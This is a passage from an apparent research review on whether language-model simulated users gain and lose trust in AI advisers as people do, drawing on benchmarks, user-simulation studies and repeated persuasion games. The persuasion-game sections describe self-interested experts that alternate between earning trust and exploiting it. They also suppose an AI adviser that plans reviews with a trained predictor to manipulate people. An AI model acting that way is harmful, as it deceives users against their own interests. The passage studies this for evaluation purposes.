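10.0086 − (10.2624 − 0.30) = 0.0462

The team pays 0.30 for a test that saves it about 0.046, so buying the test leaves it 0.254 worse off on average. Sol skipped the test, but the other six models bought it. One of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, saw the source pass and made the best choices from there on, so its later decisions alone would not reveal that buying the test was a mistake.

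The archive test was at least somewhat useful, but 61 of the 108 wasteful tests that the models bought had no expected benefit even before the fee. A model can learn something about its partner from a test and still gain no benefit, if it should do the same thing whatever the result. For example, if the man with the savings adviser had already decided to leave his money where it was, looking up the fund's charges might tell him a lot about the adviser but wouldn't change what he did that week. It could still be useful if it changed how he treated later advice, and Chu and Huang's calculation includes such later benefits.

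A model that often tested its partner could still miss other ways to learn about it. Chu and Huang compared two versions of seven types of task, with the same payoffs in both. In the first, the model could pay for an audit of its partner. In the second, it had to learn about the partner by choosing a suitable way to divide the ordinary work. Claude Sonnet 5 bought the audit in all seven cases but never made the best choice in the second version. It seems to have recognised the value of information mainly when it was offered an audit.

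A model can also respond to evidence in the right direction and still choose badly. The researchers gave each model 36 pairs of histories, and in most pairs the two histories called for different actions. Sonnet 5 correctly changed or kept its choice in all 36 pairs, but both choices were optimal in only 31. In one pair, the best policy was to keep a partner's ordinary contract after a success and switch to a performance contract after a failure. Sonnet 5 was rightly more cautious after the failure, but it was too cautious both times. It chose the performance contract after the success and a guaranteed contract, which is even more protective, after the failure.

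Wrong beliefs about the partner explained only some of the models' mistakes. In 24 scenarios, the researchers also gave the models the exact probabilities that a perfect reasoner would have inferred from the evidence. Among decisions made with the same history, GPT-6 Luna corrected four mistakes and made three new ones, while Haiku 4.5 corrected six and made five new ones. A model can therefore have accurate information about its partner's reliability and still make the wrong decision. Each model completed each scenario only once, so some of these changes may be random variation.

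### Optimal reliance and human reliance

A model that relies on its partner exactly as much as it should doesn't behave like most people. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), 127 people did a detection task with and without a diagnostic aid. With the aid, they always performed worse than the best strategy would have, and they fell furthest short when the aid was most reliable and when the task was most difficult. They didn't increase their reliance enough when the aid warranted it.

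In a fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people responded too little to an AI's predictions, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. But people also put in less effort when the AI was confident. So a person may ignore good advice in one case and fail to examine bad advice in another. A simulated user based on a near-optimal model would probably make both mistakes less often, and raising or lowering its overall trust wouldn't reproduce the combination.

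The more capable models in Chen's study adjust their checking in the same direction as people. They check a reliable partner less, check more after most failures, and then take time to reduce their checking again. Sol comes close to an ideal decision-maker, and newer models also bet more accurately on algorithms. But the experiments used different models and very different tasks, so these results don't establish that models no longer show human-like trust.

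Chu and Huang's prompt gave the probabilities and costs, so a model good at calculation could work out the answer. Chen's agents knew the costs, but they had to learn D's reliability over eleven games from clues that didn't always identify the culprit. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) found a related difference in games with models and people. Reasoning models could solve games that were analytically clear but had trouble with games that required inferring what another player was thinking.

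*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) gave 20 models the same choices between two gambles, such as one with a 70% chance of $100, but varied how the models learned the odds. Sometimes the prompt stated the probabilities, and sometimes it listed 20 or 100 past outcomes. The researchers also gave the choices to 360 people and compared all the answers with those of an ideal player who maximises the expected payoff. The leading reasoning models' choices correlated with the ideal player's at 0.86 to 1, compared with 0.14 for people. The researchers attribute the low human figure partly to their selection of gambles, which brought out people's departures from the ideal.

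When the prompt listed outcomes instead of probabilities, all the leading models moved closer to people and further from the ideal. The change was small for GPT-5.1 and large for models without reasoning training. People moved toward the ideal, which accounts for some of the increased similarity. This supports the idea that the form of the evidence affects how human-like a model appears. But the models still read a list and chose once, rather than working with a partner over several games.

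Models that performed worse didn't behave much more like people, either. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the weakest models in Chu and Huang's benchmark, came closest among the leading models to the human choices in this experiment, but its correlation with them was only 0.42.

A model that learns from experience can still learn differently from a person. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had five models, all older than Chen's, draw cards from four decks with unknown payoffs. All five did better than the human participants, and most found the good decks sooner. The models also chose more consistently and mostly reacted more strongly to losses. In a separate betting task with stated odds, people bet much more when the odds improved, while the models changed their bets less. The researchers warn against using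 such models as stand-ins for people in behavioural research.

*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) offers a theoretical reason for the gap. Behavioural economists often describe a human choice as the optimal choice plus a correction for the limits on what people can compute. A language model has learned from texts that contain worked-out solutions, so it can retrieve the optimal choice without facing those limits. On this account, instructing a model to show a human bias only makes it retrieve a description of the bias.

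This may help explain Sol's performance, since its training data very likely included the probability theory that the scenarios required. It explains the other models' performance less well, because they must have had access to much of the same theory, yet they bought worthless tests and missed what they could have learned from ordinary work. These models also depart from the optimum, but nobody has shown that their departures match those of humans.

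To find out whether Chen's models respond as strongly as people do, researchers would need to have people play the same game, with the same schedules and the same price for a check. Even then, D would be an odd stand-in for the savings adviser, because its failures are scripted and it gains nothing from the other agents' trust. The adviser's company earns more if the man stops checking, so the adviser may have a reason to be reliable until he does.

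## Simulated users and people on the same tasks

Most models in the last three sections answered as themselves, and the rest played people in economic games. Some researchers have put a model in the place of an AI system's user and compared it with real users doing the same task. The comparison most relevant to trust is a 2026 replication of *Rel-A.I.*, an experiment on when people rely on an AI's answer.

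### A trivia game with hidden answers

In *Rel-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), people played a trivia game with an AI agent. The player saw a question and the opening words of the agent's reply, such as "I'm certain it's...", but not the answer, and then chose to rely on the answer or look it up later. Relying on a correct answer earned points, relying on a wrong one lost points, and looking it up scored zero. The points didn't affect anyone's pay.

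Because the answer was hidden, players had to judge the agent by how sure it sounded. The researchers used opening words that public language models often generate, sorted them into expressions of certainty ("I'm certain it's"), moderate certainty ("I believe it's") and doubt ("It could be"), and measured how often people relied on each kind.

One of their three experiments varied what players had already heard from the agent. Fifty people each went through the same 30 geography questions with two agents, one confident and one doubtful. Each agent gave 20 moderately certain replies. The confident agent's other ten replies expressed certainty, and the doubtful agent's expressed doubt.

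Players relied on the confident agent's moderately certain replies 52.4% of the time and on the doubtful agent's 57.4% of the time. (The text of the paper gives 49% and 54%, the same gap.) Yet they rated the confident agent as more competent, at 3.35 out of 5 compared with 2.45, and 74% were willing to work with it again, compared with 39.8% for the doubtful one. "I'm pretty sure" probably sounds like a warning from an agent that usually says "I'm certain". Anyone going by the ratings alone would have wrongly predicted which agent's moderately certain replies people relied on more.

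The evidence for the five-point gap is weaker than the paper's significance test suggests. The test appears to treat 1,000 resampled averages for each agent as separate observations, which can make almost any gap look significant. If all the players' decisions were independent, the gap would be a little over twice its standard error.

This experiment shows that earlier interaction with an AI can change how much people rely on its next message. But the earlier messages differed in tone, not in how often the agent was wrong, so the experiment doesn't show how a visible error affects reliance. It was also designed to have people meet several agents in one sitting, not to track their reliance on one agent over time.

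### The replication with simulated users

*Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) replicated a different *Rel-A.I.* experiment, which varied the subject of the questions. In the human version, 50 people answered 90 questions about college mathematics, abstract algebra, philosophy, world religion and law. Wang and Hu used the same questions but had to reconstruct which degree of certainty went with each one, because the published data don't include this.

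Four small open models generated a decision to rely on the answer or look it up. The default prompt had no persona, so it was closer to testing the models' own decisions than to simulating a user. A second version added one of eight personas, which differed in familiarity with trivia, whether they usually checked answers and how much they used chat assistants. Wang and Hu also tested three larger models, and retested one of the small ones, by measuring the probability each model assigned to relying on the answer. They averaged this over both orders of the two options, because models can favour whichever option comes first.

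These are some of the reliance rates, averaged over the five subjects:

| | Agent sounds certain | Moderately certain | Doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87% | 54% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10% | 13% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 20% | 14% | 1% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 93% | 93% | 77% |
| Phi-3.5 mini with personas | 82% | 79% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5 72B (probability) | 35% | 22% | 0% |
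| Mistral Small (probability) | 43% | 33% | 11% |

Most of the models relied on the agent far less than people did, although Phi-3.5 mini accepted even doubtful answers about three-quarters of the time. An evaluator might therefore conclude that a dishonest adviser was harmless if the simulated user was Qwen2.5 0.5B, or that almost everyone would follow its advice if the simulated user was Phi-3.5 mini.

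Wang and Hu measured two kinds of error, the first being the average distance between the model's reliance rate and the human rate over all 15 combinations of subject and certainty. Mistral Small had the lowest error of the four models in the probability test, at 22.5 percentage points. Always predicting the overall human average of 50% would have given an error of 27.2 points.

The second kind of error concerns differences between subjects. When the agent sounded certain, for example, people relied on it 6.8 points more for mathematics than for law. For each pair of subjects, the researchers calculated

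effect error = | (model rate for subject 1 − model rate for subject 2) − (human rate for subject 1 − human rate for subject 2) |

and averaged the results over all the pairs. Assuming that the subject makes no difference gives an average error of 4.6 points, and Wang and Hu estimate that a repeat of the experiment with 50 new people would give about 3.5. None of the models beat 4.6. Qwen2.5 0.5B matched it by never relying on anything, while Mistral Small had an error of 8.3 points and Qwen2.5 72B had one of 19.6.

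Adding personas brought Phi-3.5 mini's reliance rates closer to the human ones, reducing the first kind of error from 37.8 points to 20.0, but the second kind rose from 10.3 points to 17.2. Similarly, adjusting a persona until it follows advice about as often as people do could make its response to a visible error less realistic.

The models also responded to the agent's stated specialty. Wang and Hu presented each question with the agent labelled as a specialist in each of the five subjects. When the label matched the question, reliance on certain-sounding answers rose by an average of 6.9 points for Qwen2.5 7B, 13.3 for Mistral Small and 23.7 for Qwen2.5 72B. A dishonest adviser can claim any specialty, so an exaggerated response to the claim would matter in a test. Nobody knows whether the models' response is exaggerated, because there are no human results for the label alone.

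Only eight of the 30 human differences between subjects are distinguishable from chance in Wang and Hu's main analysis, so the experiment is a weak test of whether models get the direction right. It also included no frontier models, and the largest model had 72 billion parameters.

Wang and Hu did not replicate the experiment with the confident and doubtful agents. Their set-up couldn't have reproduced its result because they put every question in a fresh conversation, so a model would have no record of how either agent usually spoke. Evaluators could include the agent's earlier replies in the prompt as an easy first test of whether a simulated user's reliance depends on the history of the conversation.

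### Customer service with real and simulated customers

In τ-bench, a benchmark for AI agents, the agent chats with an airline or retail customer and changes records in a database. A task succeeds if the final records are correct and, in the retail version, the agent also gives the customer the right information. A language model normally plays the customer, but two studies used people instead.

The larger one is the comparison of 451 people with 31 simulators mentioned earlier. Zhou and colleagues (whose first author is a different Zhou from the one who led *Rel-A.I.*) collected three human conversations for each of 165 tasks and ran the simulators on the same tasks with the same agent, GPT-5.2. To compare how often people and simulators did something, they used a score from 0 to 100:

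similarity = 100 × 2 × min(*m*, *h*) / (*m* + *h*)

where *m* is the simulator's rate and *h* is the human rate. For example, GPT-4o changed its approach in 19.1% of its turns, compared with 8.4% for people, which gives a similarity of 61. A simulator that did so in only 3.7% of its turns would get the same score, so the score doesn't show whether a simulator does too much of something or too little.

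The researchers combined such scores into four measures of behaviour: communication style, how much information users give at once, how they handle uncertainty, and how they react to problems. They then averaged these with two others: whether the agent succeeds about as often with simulated users as with people on tasks of similar difficulty, and how closely the two groups' ratings match. On the resulting index, separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

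More capable models did not reliably score higher, except among OpenAI's GPT models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.0, below the smaller GPT-4o mini at 72.1. Four models trained specifically to simulate users or write like people scored between 46.9 and 67.2. When the researchers gave GPT-5 mini a persona prompt based on their findings, some behaviours became more human, but the overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 50-task test.

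Simulated customers were easier for the agent to serve than people were. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people, and its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8%. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its turns were polite and 1.0% were short, compared with 15.3% and 29.0% of people's turns.

To measure how users react to problems, the researchers counted emotional words, accusations and changes of approach in every turn, not only in turns that followed a mistake, so the result is not a measure of trust after an error. GPT-5.1 scored 88.1, not far below the 93.5 for people compared with each other, but a simulator could score well while expressing annoyance at the wrong moments.

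### Generous ratings

The ratings are more relevant to trust. Participants filled in a survey after each conversation, and language models rated the same conversations. Zhou and colleagues looked most closely at GPT-5.1, whose agreement with people was about average. It overrated the agent's human-likeness by 55% of the scale and its overall quality by 18%. It also gave higher ratings than people did for willingness to use the agent again, but slightly lower ones for whether the agent had completed the task.

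This combination suggests that simulated users may lose too little trust after a failure. More than a third of the conversations with people failed by the benchmark's own standard. GPT-5.1 did not rate task completion too high, as it should have if it had overlooked the failures. It seems to have detected them at least as often as people did, yet it was more willing to return. A simulated user like this could catch the savings adviser's mistake in week three and still return in week four with little loss of trust.

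The inference is still loose. These averages combine successful and failed conversations, so the extra generosity could have come mostly from the successful ones. Users also rated their willingness to use an agent again only once, with no later session in which to follow or check its advice. A simulated user can be friendly and generous without taking an agent's advice, and in the *Rel-A.I.* replication, most models relied too little on an agent with no track record.

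Zhou and colleagues also found that people and the benchmark often disagreed about whether a task had failed. People judged the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark scored as failures. In a third of the conversations it scored as successes, people thought the agent had failed or only partly succeeded. An experiment on trust therefore can't treat the benchmark's score as a record of the errors people notice. A person may leave satisfied after a failed task and learn nothing from the failure, or lose trust because the agent correctly refused a refund.

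### Which model and which people

Seshadri and colleagues first tested how much the choice of simulator affects the agent's success rate. They kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a range of almost nine percentage points.

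They then compared simulated customers with people on 18 tasks at six levels of difficulty. The levels came from how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer, from 0% to 100%. Their measure, *calibration error*, is the average distance between the success rates with real and simulated customers across the levels, weighted by how many human conversations there were at each level:

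calibration error = Σ *w* × | human success rate − simulated success rate |

For participants in the United States, this gap was 15.1 points. The overall averages differ by much less because errors in opposite directions largely cancel out. The agent's average success was 45.2% with American participants and 50% with simulated customers, the latter by design because the researchers chose three tasks from each level. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed in simulation, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks it had completed 60% of the time in simulation.

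Some of the gap on the hardest tasks may be chance. An agent that completes a task 30% of the time will fail it five times in a row about one time in six, which would put the task in the 0% group. Rerunning those tasks with simulated customers would probably also give a success rate above zero. But this effect can't explain the drop from 60% to 39%.

The simulator represented some people worse than others. The calibration error was 11.7 points for white speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often with the second group (39.4% compared with 50.6%). Among people aged 18 to 34, the error was 18.9 points for participants in India, 17.6 in Nigeria and 15.6 in Kenya, compared with 13.0 for young speakers of Standard American English. A simulator that seems realistic on average could therefore give a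 misleading picture of the people who have the most trouble with the agent. These one-off conversations can't show whether those people's trust also changes differently with repeated use.

Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. They blamed the customer for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulated customers. Customer mistakes could affect trust as well, since a person who misreads an instruction may blame the agent for the result. A simulated user that follows instructions more precisely would less often lose trust in the agent unfairly.

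### Getting the direction right and the size wrong

*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) compared simulated users with people on whether they accept an AI's judgment. It used data from 522 people who rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. Some of them also saw an AI system's verdict on each headline, from "Inaccurate" to "Accurate". For every human rating, the researchers wrote a prompt containing the participant's political affiliation and other known traits, the headline and any verdict shown, then had three models rate the headline as that person.

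The AI's verdicts raised the average rating slightly among people, and ratings from all three models shifted in the same direction. The study measured the size of the effect with partial eta squared, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that an effect explains after setting aside the other effects in the analysis. It was about 0.003 for people, 0.002 for GPT-5.2 and 0.001 for Gemma 2 9B, but 0.168 for Llama 3.2 3B, more than 50 times the human figure. Part of Llama's excess may arise because the study turned off random sampling, so a model gives the same rating whenever it receives the same prompt. With less random variation in the ratings, a shift as large as the one among people would explain a larger share of the remaining variation.

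GPT-5.2's close match is encouraging, but the effect it matched is a small average one. The match also can't reflect any learning about the AI, because the models, unlike the participants, had no record of earlier headlines.

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanStudy-Bench*, compared effects over a wider range of experiments. They rebuilt 12 classic studies, including the trust game, and ran ten models through them with four kinds of prompt, from no persona at all to a full life story. One of their scores estimates the probability that the human and simulated results support the same conclusion about whether an effect exists. In its simplest form, it is

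agreement = *p*_h × *p*_s + (1 − *p*_h)(1 − *p*_s)

where *p*_h and *p*_s are the probabilities that the effect exists, judging by the human and the simulated data. If the human data make an effect 95% likely and the simulated data make it 20% likely, the agreement is 0.19 + 0.04 = 0.23. The best combination of model and prompt averaged 0.53.

Agreement on individual tests was mostly close to 0 or 1, which the averages hide. Simulated participants usually either reproduced an effect clearly or missed it almost completely, so a simulator that reproduces the drop in trust after an error may still miss the slow recovery entirely. The models did worse on the well-known strategic games, including the trust game, than on the social psychology experiments, even though they usually recognised the classic studies.

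The second score compares the sizes of the effects. It multiplies the correlation between human and simulated effects by a penalty for simulated effects that are too large or too small overall. Suppose three effects are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 in people, and 2, 5 and 8 in simulation. The correlation is perfect, but the score is only about 0.05 because every simulated effect is ten times too large.

Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest score, 0.265, while an ideal repeat of the studies with new people would score about 0.93. Haiku got the overall scale roughly right, with a penalty factor of 0.90, but its correlation was only 0.29, and no model's correlation exceeded 0.31. The models often couldn't tell which effects are large in people and which are small, which is another reason not to use them to compare an apology with a denial. The benchmark can't test how trust develops over weeks because its selection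 rules exclude studies that involve long-term training.

### Average people and particular people

Even a simulator that got the average effect right might not reproduce the differences between people, which are large in trust experiments. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, examined this problem in four collections of survey answers. They split each person's answer into two parts:

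answer = average answer to the question + this person's difference from the average

In one of the four collections, the models' average answers correlated at 0.77 with the human averages. But across all four, the models' predictions accounted for only 1.8% to 10.8% of the variation in how individuals differed from the average. In every collection, predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the model.

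People's answers are partly inconsistent, and no model could predict the inconsistent part. To allow for this, Ahn and colleagues used a survey that asked the same people the same questions about four weeks apart. About 61% of the variation in how people differed from the average was stable, and most of that was reactions to particular questions, not a general tendency to answer high or low. The model recovered only about a tenth of these stable individual reactions, while a person's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%.

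The study adds to the earlier doubts about personas, though it wasn't about trust. Rich personas helped least with reactions to particular questions, and a wary person's reaction to an adviser getting an interest rate wrong is more like one of these. Training on human answers didn't solve the problem. In one collection, it raised the spread of the model's answers from 63% of the human spread to 93%, but the model recovered less of people's individual reactions than it had before training. A group of simulated users could therefore include convincing numbers of forgiving and unforgiving people but assign these traits to the wrong personas.

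### The missing multi-session comparison

None of these comparisons measures how trust changes between sessions. A limited search found no study in which people and simulated users saw the same series of AI successes and errors over several sessions.

Researchers could start from the experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), in which people had five conversations with an LLM adviser that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. They relied more on an adviser that had been helpful than on one that had been unhelpful, but only when they learned after each conversation whether their answer was correct. In one of the paper's examples, an adviser that had been right four times talked a participant out of a correct answer, much as the savings adviser does in week nine.

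Simulated users could go through the same five conversations, with the earlier ones and any feedback in their context window. The version without feedback would be especially informative, because a capable model may be able to answer the questions correctly on its own and so detect bad advice that people could not. The simulated user's trust would then fall in response to that advice, and evaluators might mistake this for a human reaction. They could check by asking the model the same questions without an adviser and separately analysing the ones it gets wrong.

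Five conversations could show whether people and simulated users lose trust at a similar rate, but may be too few to compare how quickly they regain it. In the earlier Beta model example, it took twelve successes to regain the trust lost after one failure.

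## Repeated persuasion by an expert with its own interests

Most advisers in the experiments so far had nothing to gain from giving bad advice. The savings adviser and the expert in a *persuasion game* do. In a persuasion game, one player, the expert, knows something the other doesn't and chooses what to reveal to influence the other's decision. *Predicting Decisions in Language Based Persuasion Games* (Apel, Erev and colleagues, 2020) introduces a repeated version that uses ordinary language.

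Two people play ten rounds, one as a travel expert and the other as a customer. In each round, the expert sees seven Booking.com reviews of a new hotel, with their scores, and sends the customer the text of one. The customer doesn't see any scores, and either books the hotel or stays at home. The computer then draws one of the seven scores, *s*, at random. The payoffs in points are:

| | Customer | Expert |
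|---|---|---|
| Customer books | *s* − 8 | 1 |
| Customer stays at home | 0 | 0 |

Both players see *s* after every round, even if the customer stayed at home.

Six of the ten hotels had an average score above 8, so a fully informed customer would have booked six. Across 408 pairs, customers booked 7.18 on average. A person who keeps following an expert known to exaggerate may be acting sensibly. Suppose the expert praises one hotel with an average score of 9 and another with 7.5. A customer who can't tell them apart gains 0.25 points per booking on average, so booking both makes sense. In a simplified version of the game without any history, Apel and colleagues showed that an expert could get nine of the ten hotels booked in this way.

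Experts exaggerated more as the game went on, and customers booked somewhat less. Apel and colleagues suggest that customers may have lost trust or come to understand the game better. From one round to the next, though, customers were generally more likely to book after a low score than after a high one, and the researchers think they were partly trying to make up for losses. This pattern does not necessarily contradict the usual drop in trust after an error. A low score can follow an honest review, because the score is a random draw. Every customer also saw the same ten hotels in some order, so the hotels left after a poor one were slightly better on average.

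### Experts that follow fixed rules

*Human Choice Prediction in Language-based Persuasion Games* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2023) turned the game into a phone app and replaced the human expert with simple programs acting as travel agents. Players scored a point for booking a good hotel (one with an average score of at least 8) or skipping a bad one. About half the hotels were good. The instructions warned players that the travel agents were rewarded for every booking, even of a bad hotel.

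The main set had six experts, with these rules for choosing a review:

| Expert | Good hotel | Bad hotel |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Best | Best |
| Average | Closest to the average score | Closest to the average score |
| Honest | Best | Worst |
| Ambiguous | Best | Closest to the average score |
| Choice-based adaptive | Closest to the average score if the player booked last time, otherwise best | Same rule |
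| Points-based adaptive | Closest to the average score | Best if the player has more points than bookings, otherwise worst |

The last expert behaves most like the savings adviser. A correct booking adds one to both the player's points and bookings, so points exceed bookings only when the player has skipped more bad hotels than they have booked. A player who believes every review skips the first bad hotel, which comes with a truthful warning, and books the second, which comes with its best review. Points and bookings are then equal again, so the third comes with a warning, and the expert continues to alternate between earning the player's trust and taking advantage of it.

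Another program resembled trust exploitation even more closely. It sent the review closest to the average until the player made a booking, then sent the best review as long as the player kept booking. But this program belonged to a second set of experts that only 35 people played against, and the later study with language models didn't use that set.

The main dataset contains 71,579 decisions by 210 people. To reach the next expert, players had to score between 8 and 10 points in a single ten-round game, depending on the expert, and could try again as often as they liked. The dataset includes only players who beat all six experts. If some people quit because an expert kept misleading them, the data may understate how much trust people lose.

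### Predicting people from simulated players

In a later study, *Can LLMs Replace Economic Choice Prediction Labs?*, Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2026) had language models play against the same six experts. They created 15,034 simulated players with Qwen-2 72B, two sizes of Llama 3, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Chat-Bison, all now several generations old. Each simulated player received much the same instructions as the human players and was then told the result of every round.

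The prompt also included one of eight one-sentence personas, such as "Behave like a pessimistic person." One persona was optimistic, one was pessimistic, and six described someone who cared about a particular feature of the hotel, such as its price or staff. None described how readily the person trusted others. The models played people who took advice from a travel agent with a human name, not from an AI system.

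The researchers then used the simulated choices to train a much smaller neural network to predict whether a real person would book, given the current review and the earlier rounds. They tested it on 100 people who weren't in the training data, using their first two games against each expert, and repeated this with 50 random selections of people.

| Source of the training data | Correct predictions |
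|---|---|
| 110 people | 77–78% |
| 4,096 Qwen players | 79.1% |
| 4,096 simulated players with no memory | 76.6% |
| Players from Llama 3 8B, after training on the 110 people | 80.1% |

The network predicted people's choices better after training on enough simulated players than after training on 110 real ones. This is useful for anyone who needs to predict choices but can't afford a large human study. The best result still depended on human data, because it came from players generated by Llama 3 8B after the researchers had trained it on people's choices. Before that training, its players were the least useful of any model's.

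The most informative comparison is with the players that had no memory. Qwen estimated each review's score, and the player booked whenever the estimate was high enough, regardless of earlier rounds, so it had no trust to gain or lose. Yet the network trained on these players was only 2.5 points less accurate than the one trained on Qwen's ordinary players. Always predicting the more common choice would be right about 58% of the time. With 1,024 players of each kind, training on the memoryless players worked better than training on those from Chat-Bison or either Llama model.

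Memory mattered least with the Honest expert, because once players trust an honest expert, they only need to read the review. With this expert, training on memoryless players gave better predictions than training on either Qwen's ordinary players or people.

The study also includes a preliminary test in another persuasion game, from *GLEE* (2024), a framework by the same group. A language model acts as a seller and writes its own messages to the same buyer for 20 rounds. A predictor trained on 1,024 games between two models predicted human buyers better than one trained on 72 games with people, as long as it could use at least four earlier rounds. The simulated set was about 14 times as large, but simulated games are much cheaper to collect.

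### What the history finding shows

Shapira and colleagues conclude that the history of the game is important for predicting people's choices, in addition to the sentiment of the current review. The advantage of Qwen's ordinary players over the memoryless ones supports this. So does an experiment with the retrained Llama 3 8B, whose simulated players were less useful for training when they could see only the last one or two rounds instead of the full history.

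However, history can affect choices without affecting trust. Players also learn how to read reviews and may work out the expert's rule. The target score can also matter. In the study's sample prompt, the player needs 10 points from ten rounds, so one mistake makes winning impossible. After that, a player may start choosing carelessly without having changed their opinion of the expert.

The researchers also compared how people and simulated players responded to the last two rounds. They sorted decisions into 21 possible histories, according to whether the player had booked and whether that had been right, and calculated how often players booked after each one. They then compared the human and simulated rates using cosine similarity:

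similarity = Σ *h*ᵢ*s*ᵢ / (√Σ *h*ᵢ² × √Σ *s*ᵢ²)

where *h*ᵢ and *s*ᵢ are the human and simulated booking rates after history *i*. Models with a higher similarity tended to produce better training data. When the researchers grouped decisions by the review's score instead, the relationship was reversed. But they had only seven sources of simulated players to compare, and history similarity ranged only from about 0.94 to 1.

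This measure is a poor test of how trust changes. In an invented example with just two histories, people book 70% of the time after a good booking and 50% after a bad one. A simulated player who doesn't react to the outcome, and books 60% of the time in both cases, has a similarity of 0.986. One who reacts in the wrong direction, booking 50% of the time after a good booking and 70% after a bad one, still has a similarity of 0.946.

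Artificial players can also match human behaviour because of the reviews they receive, even if they remember nothing. In the earlier app study, Shapira and colleagues wrote several simple rules for artificial players. One rule, which they call "trustful", booked only if recent reviews had matched the hotels' quality. Another judged only the current review. When the researchers grouped decisions by recent history, the trustful rule's booking rates had a correlation of 0.67 with the human rates, and the memoryless rule's had a correlation of 0.70. A memoryless player that booked last time probably did so because of a good review. The expert may be one that often sends good reviews, so the player is likely to book again, and its behaviour then seems to depend on the past.

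### Why good predictions don't require a human trust curve

As an invented example, suppose people book 80% of the time while an expert has been reliable and 55% of the time just after it has misled them. Booking is the more common choice in both cases, so a predictor given only the expert's recent behavior gets the most choices right by always predicting "book". Data from a simulated player who always books would train this predictor perfectly well, but it would miss the 25-point drop in reliance that a trust curve should show.

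In the app study, the best training data were less human-like than some alternatives. The researchers trained predictors on human data plus artificial players that mixed the two rules above with random choices and became better at the game over time. Removing the random choices reduced the benefit of the artificial players by about a tenth. Yet the full mixture had a lower correlation with people's responses to recent history (0.65) than either the trustful rule or the memoryless one. The researchers suggest that the randomness, though unrelated to human behaviour, made the predictor more robust.

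Predictors trained only on simulated players also gave less reliable probabilities than those trained on people. When such a predictor gives a booking an 80% chance, people may book much more or less often. When the predictor was trained on players simulated by the retrained Llama model, the average error in these probabilities was 0.15. Adding the 110 people's choices to the training data reduced the error to 0.08 without changing the predictor's accuracy. Evaluators need reliable probabilities to estimate how many people would follow a bad recommendation.

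The 2026 study tests whether simulated choices help to predict human ones, but not whether simulated players gain and lose trust as people do. It also doesn't report how often either group booked after the expert had misled them. The 21 histories include booking a bad hotel, but the published result combines all 21 into one similarity score. Even separate rates for each history wouldn't show how players respond to being misled, because a player may have booked a bad hotel after a lukewarm review that wasn't misleading.

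The closest result is how often each expert persuaded players to book bad hotels. Most models were persuaded about as often as people, but players simulated by Chat-Bison were easier to manipulate. The Greedy expert was the most successful against both people and models. These rates are averaged over all the rounds, so they can't show whether players became warier after an expert misled them.

Researchers could answer the question with data that the group has already made public. They could count a player as misled after booking a bad hotel on the strength of a review that scored at least 8, then calculate

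change in reliance = P(book | review score, misled last round) − P(book | same review score, not misled last round)

separately for people and simulated players. They would need to compare rounds with the same expert, because the Greedy expert misleads players far more often than the Honest one. Repeating the calculation for later rounds would show how quickly reliance recovers, at least within a ten-round game.

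### From hotels to financial advice

Even a simulated player that passed this test might not react like the man with the savings adviser. The hotel players knew from the start that the agents had their own interests, and the app invited them to "outsmart" the agents. The man may not know that anyone profits from the fund. The hotel players also had nothing to check before deciding, as in the trust game with money, so their data can't show whether people check less as they come to trust an expert.

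Hotel players also found out whether each hotel was good, including the ones they skipped. If a player stopped believing an expert, they could still see its later advice turn out well and start to trust it again, without risking anything. To get the same information, the man would have to keep track of investments he had turned down. His trust might therefore recover more slowly, or not at all.

The biggest difference is when the person notices the harm. In the app, a player who books a bad hotel finds out before seeing the next review. The man may not notice the cost of the fund's charges for years, if ever. The hotel data contain no examples of how people behave after a loss they haven't noticed. The predictors also use the quality of the previous hotel as an input, which has no equivalent in week ten if the man still thinks the fund was a good choice.

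The app's experts also followed fixed rules, while an AI adviser could plan. *Designing an Automatic Agent for Repeated Language based Persuasion Games* (Raifer, Rotman and colleagues, 2021) describes an expert that predicts the customer's next decision and chooses reviews to maximise its own payoff over the whole game. An AI adviser could do the same with a predictor trained on simulated players, and might exploit people successfully even if those players were too unrealistic to use for measuring the harm.

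## Simulators with an explicit trust state

Evaluators can store a simulated user's trust as a number, write rules for changing it, and let the number determine what the user does, rather than rely on the language model to gain and lose trust as people do. This would also avoid a problem that Mannekote and colleagues found in the trust game, where models often didn't act on the beliefs in their prompts.

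*PA-User* (Zerhoudi, 2026) uses an explicit trust state to simulate people reading search results, some written by humans and some by AI. These simulated users take actions but write nothing.

### How PA-User works

Each simulated user has a separate level of trust in every *source class*, which is a subject combined with a type of author, such as finance answers written by AI. The trust level is a running tally of good and bad experience, *a* / (*a* + *b*), as in Guo and Yang's Beta model. The user also has a checking budget between 0 and 1. For each answer, the simulation goes through four steps:

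1. The user guesses whether a human or an AI wrote the answer, and is sometimes wrong.
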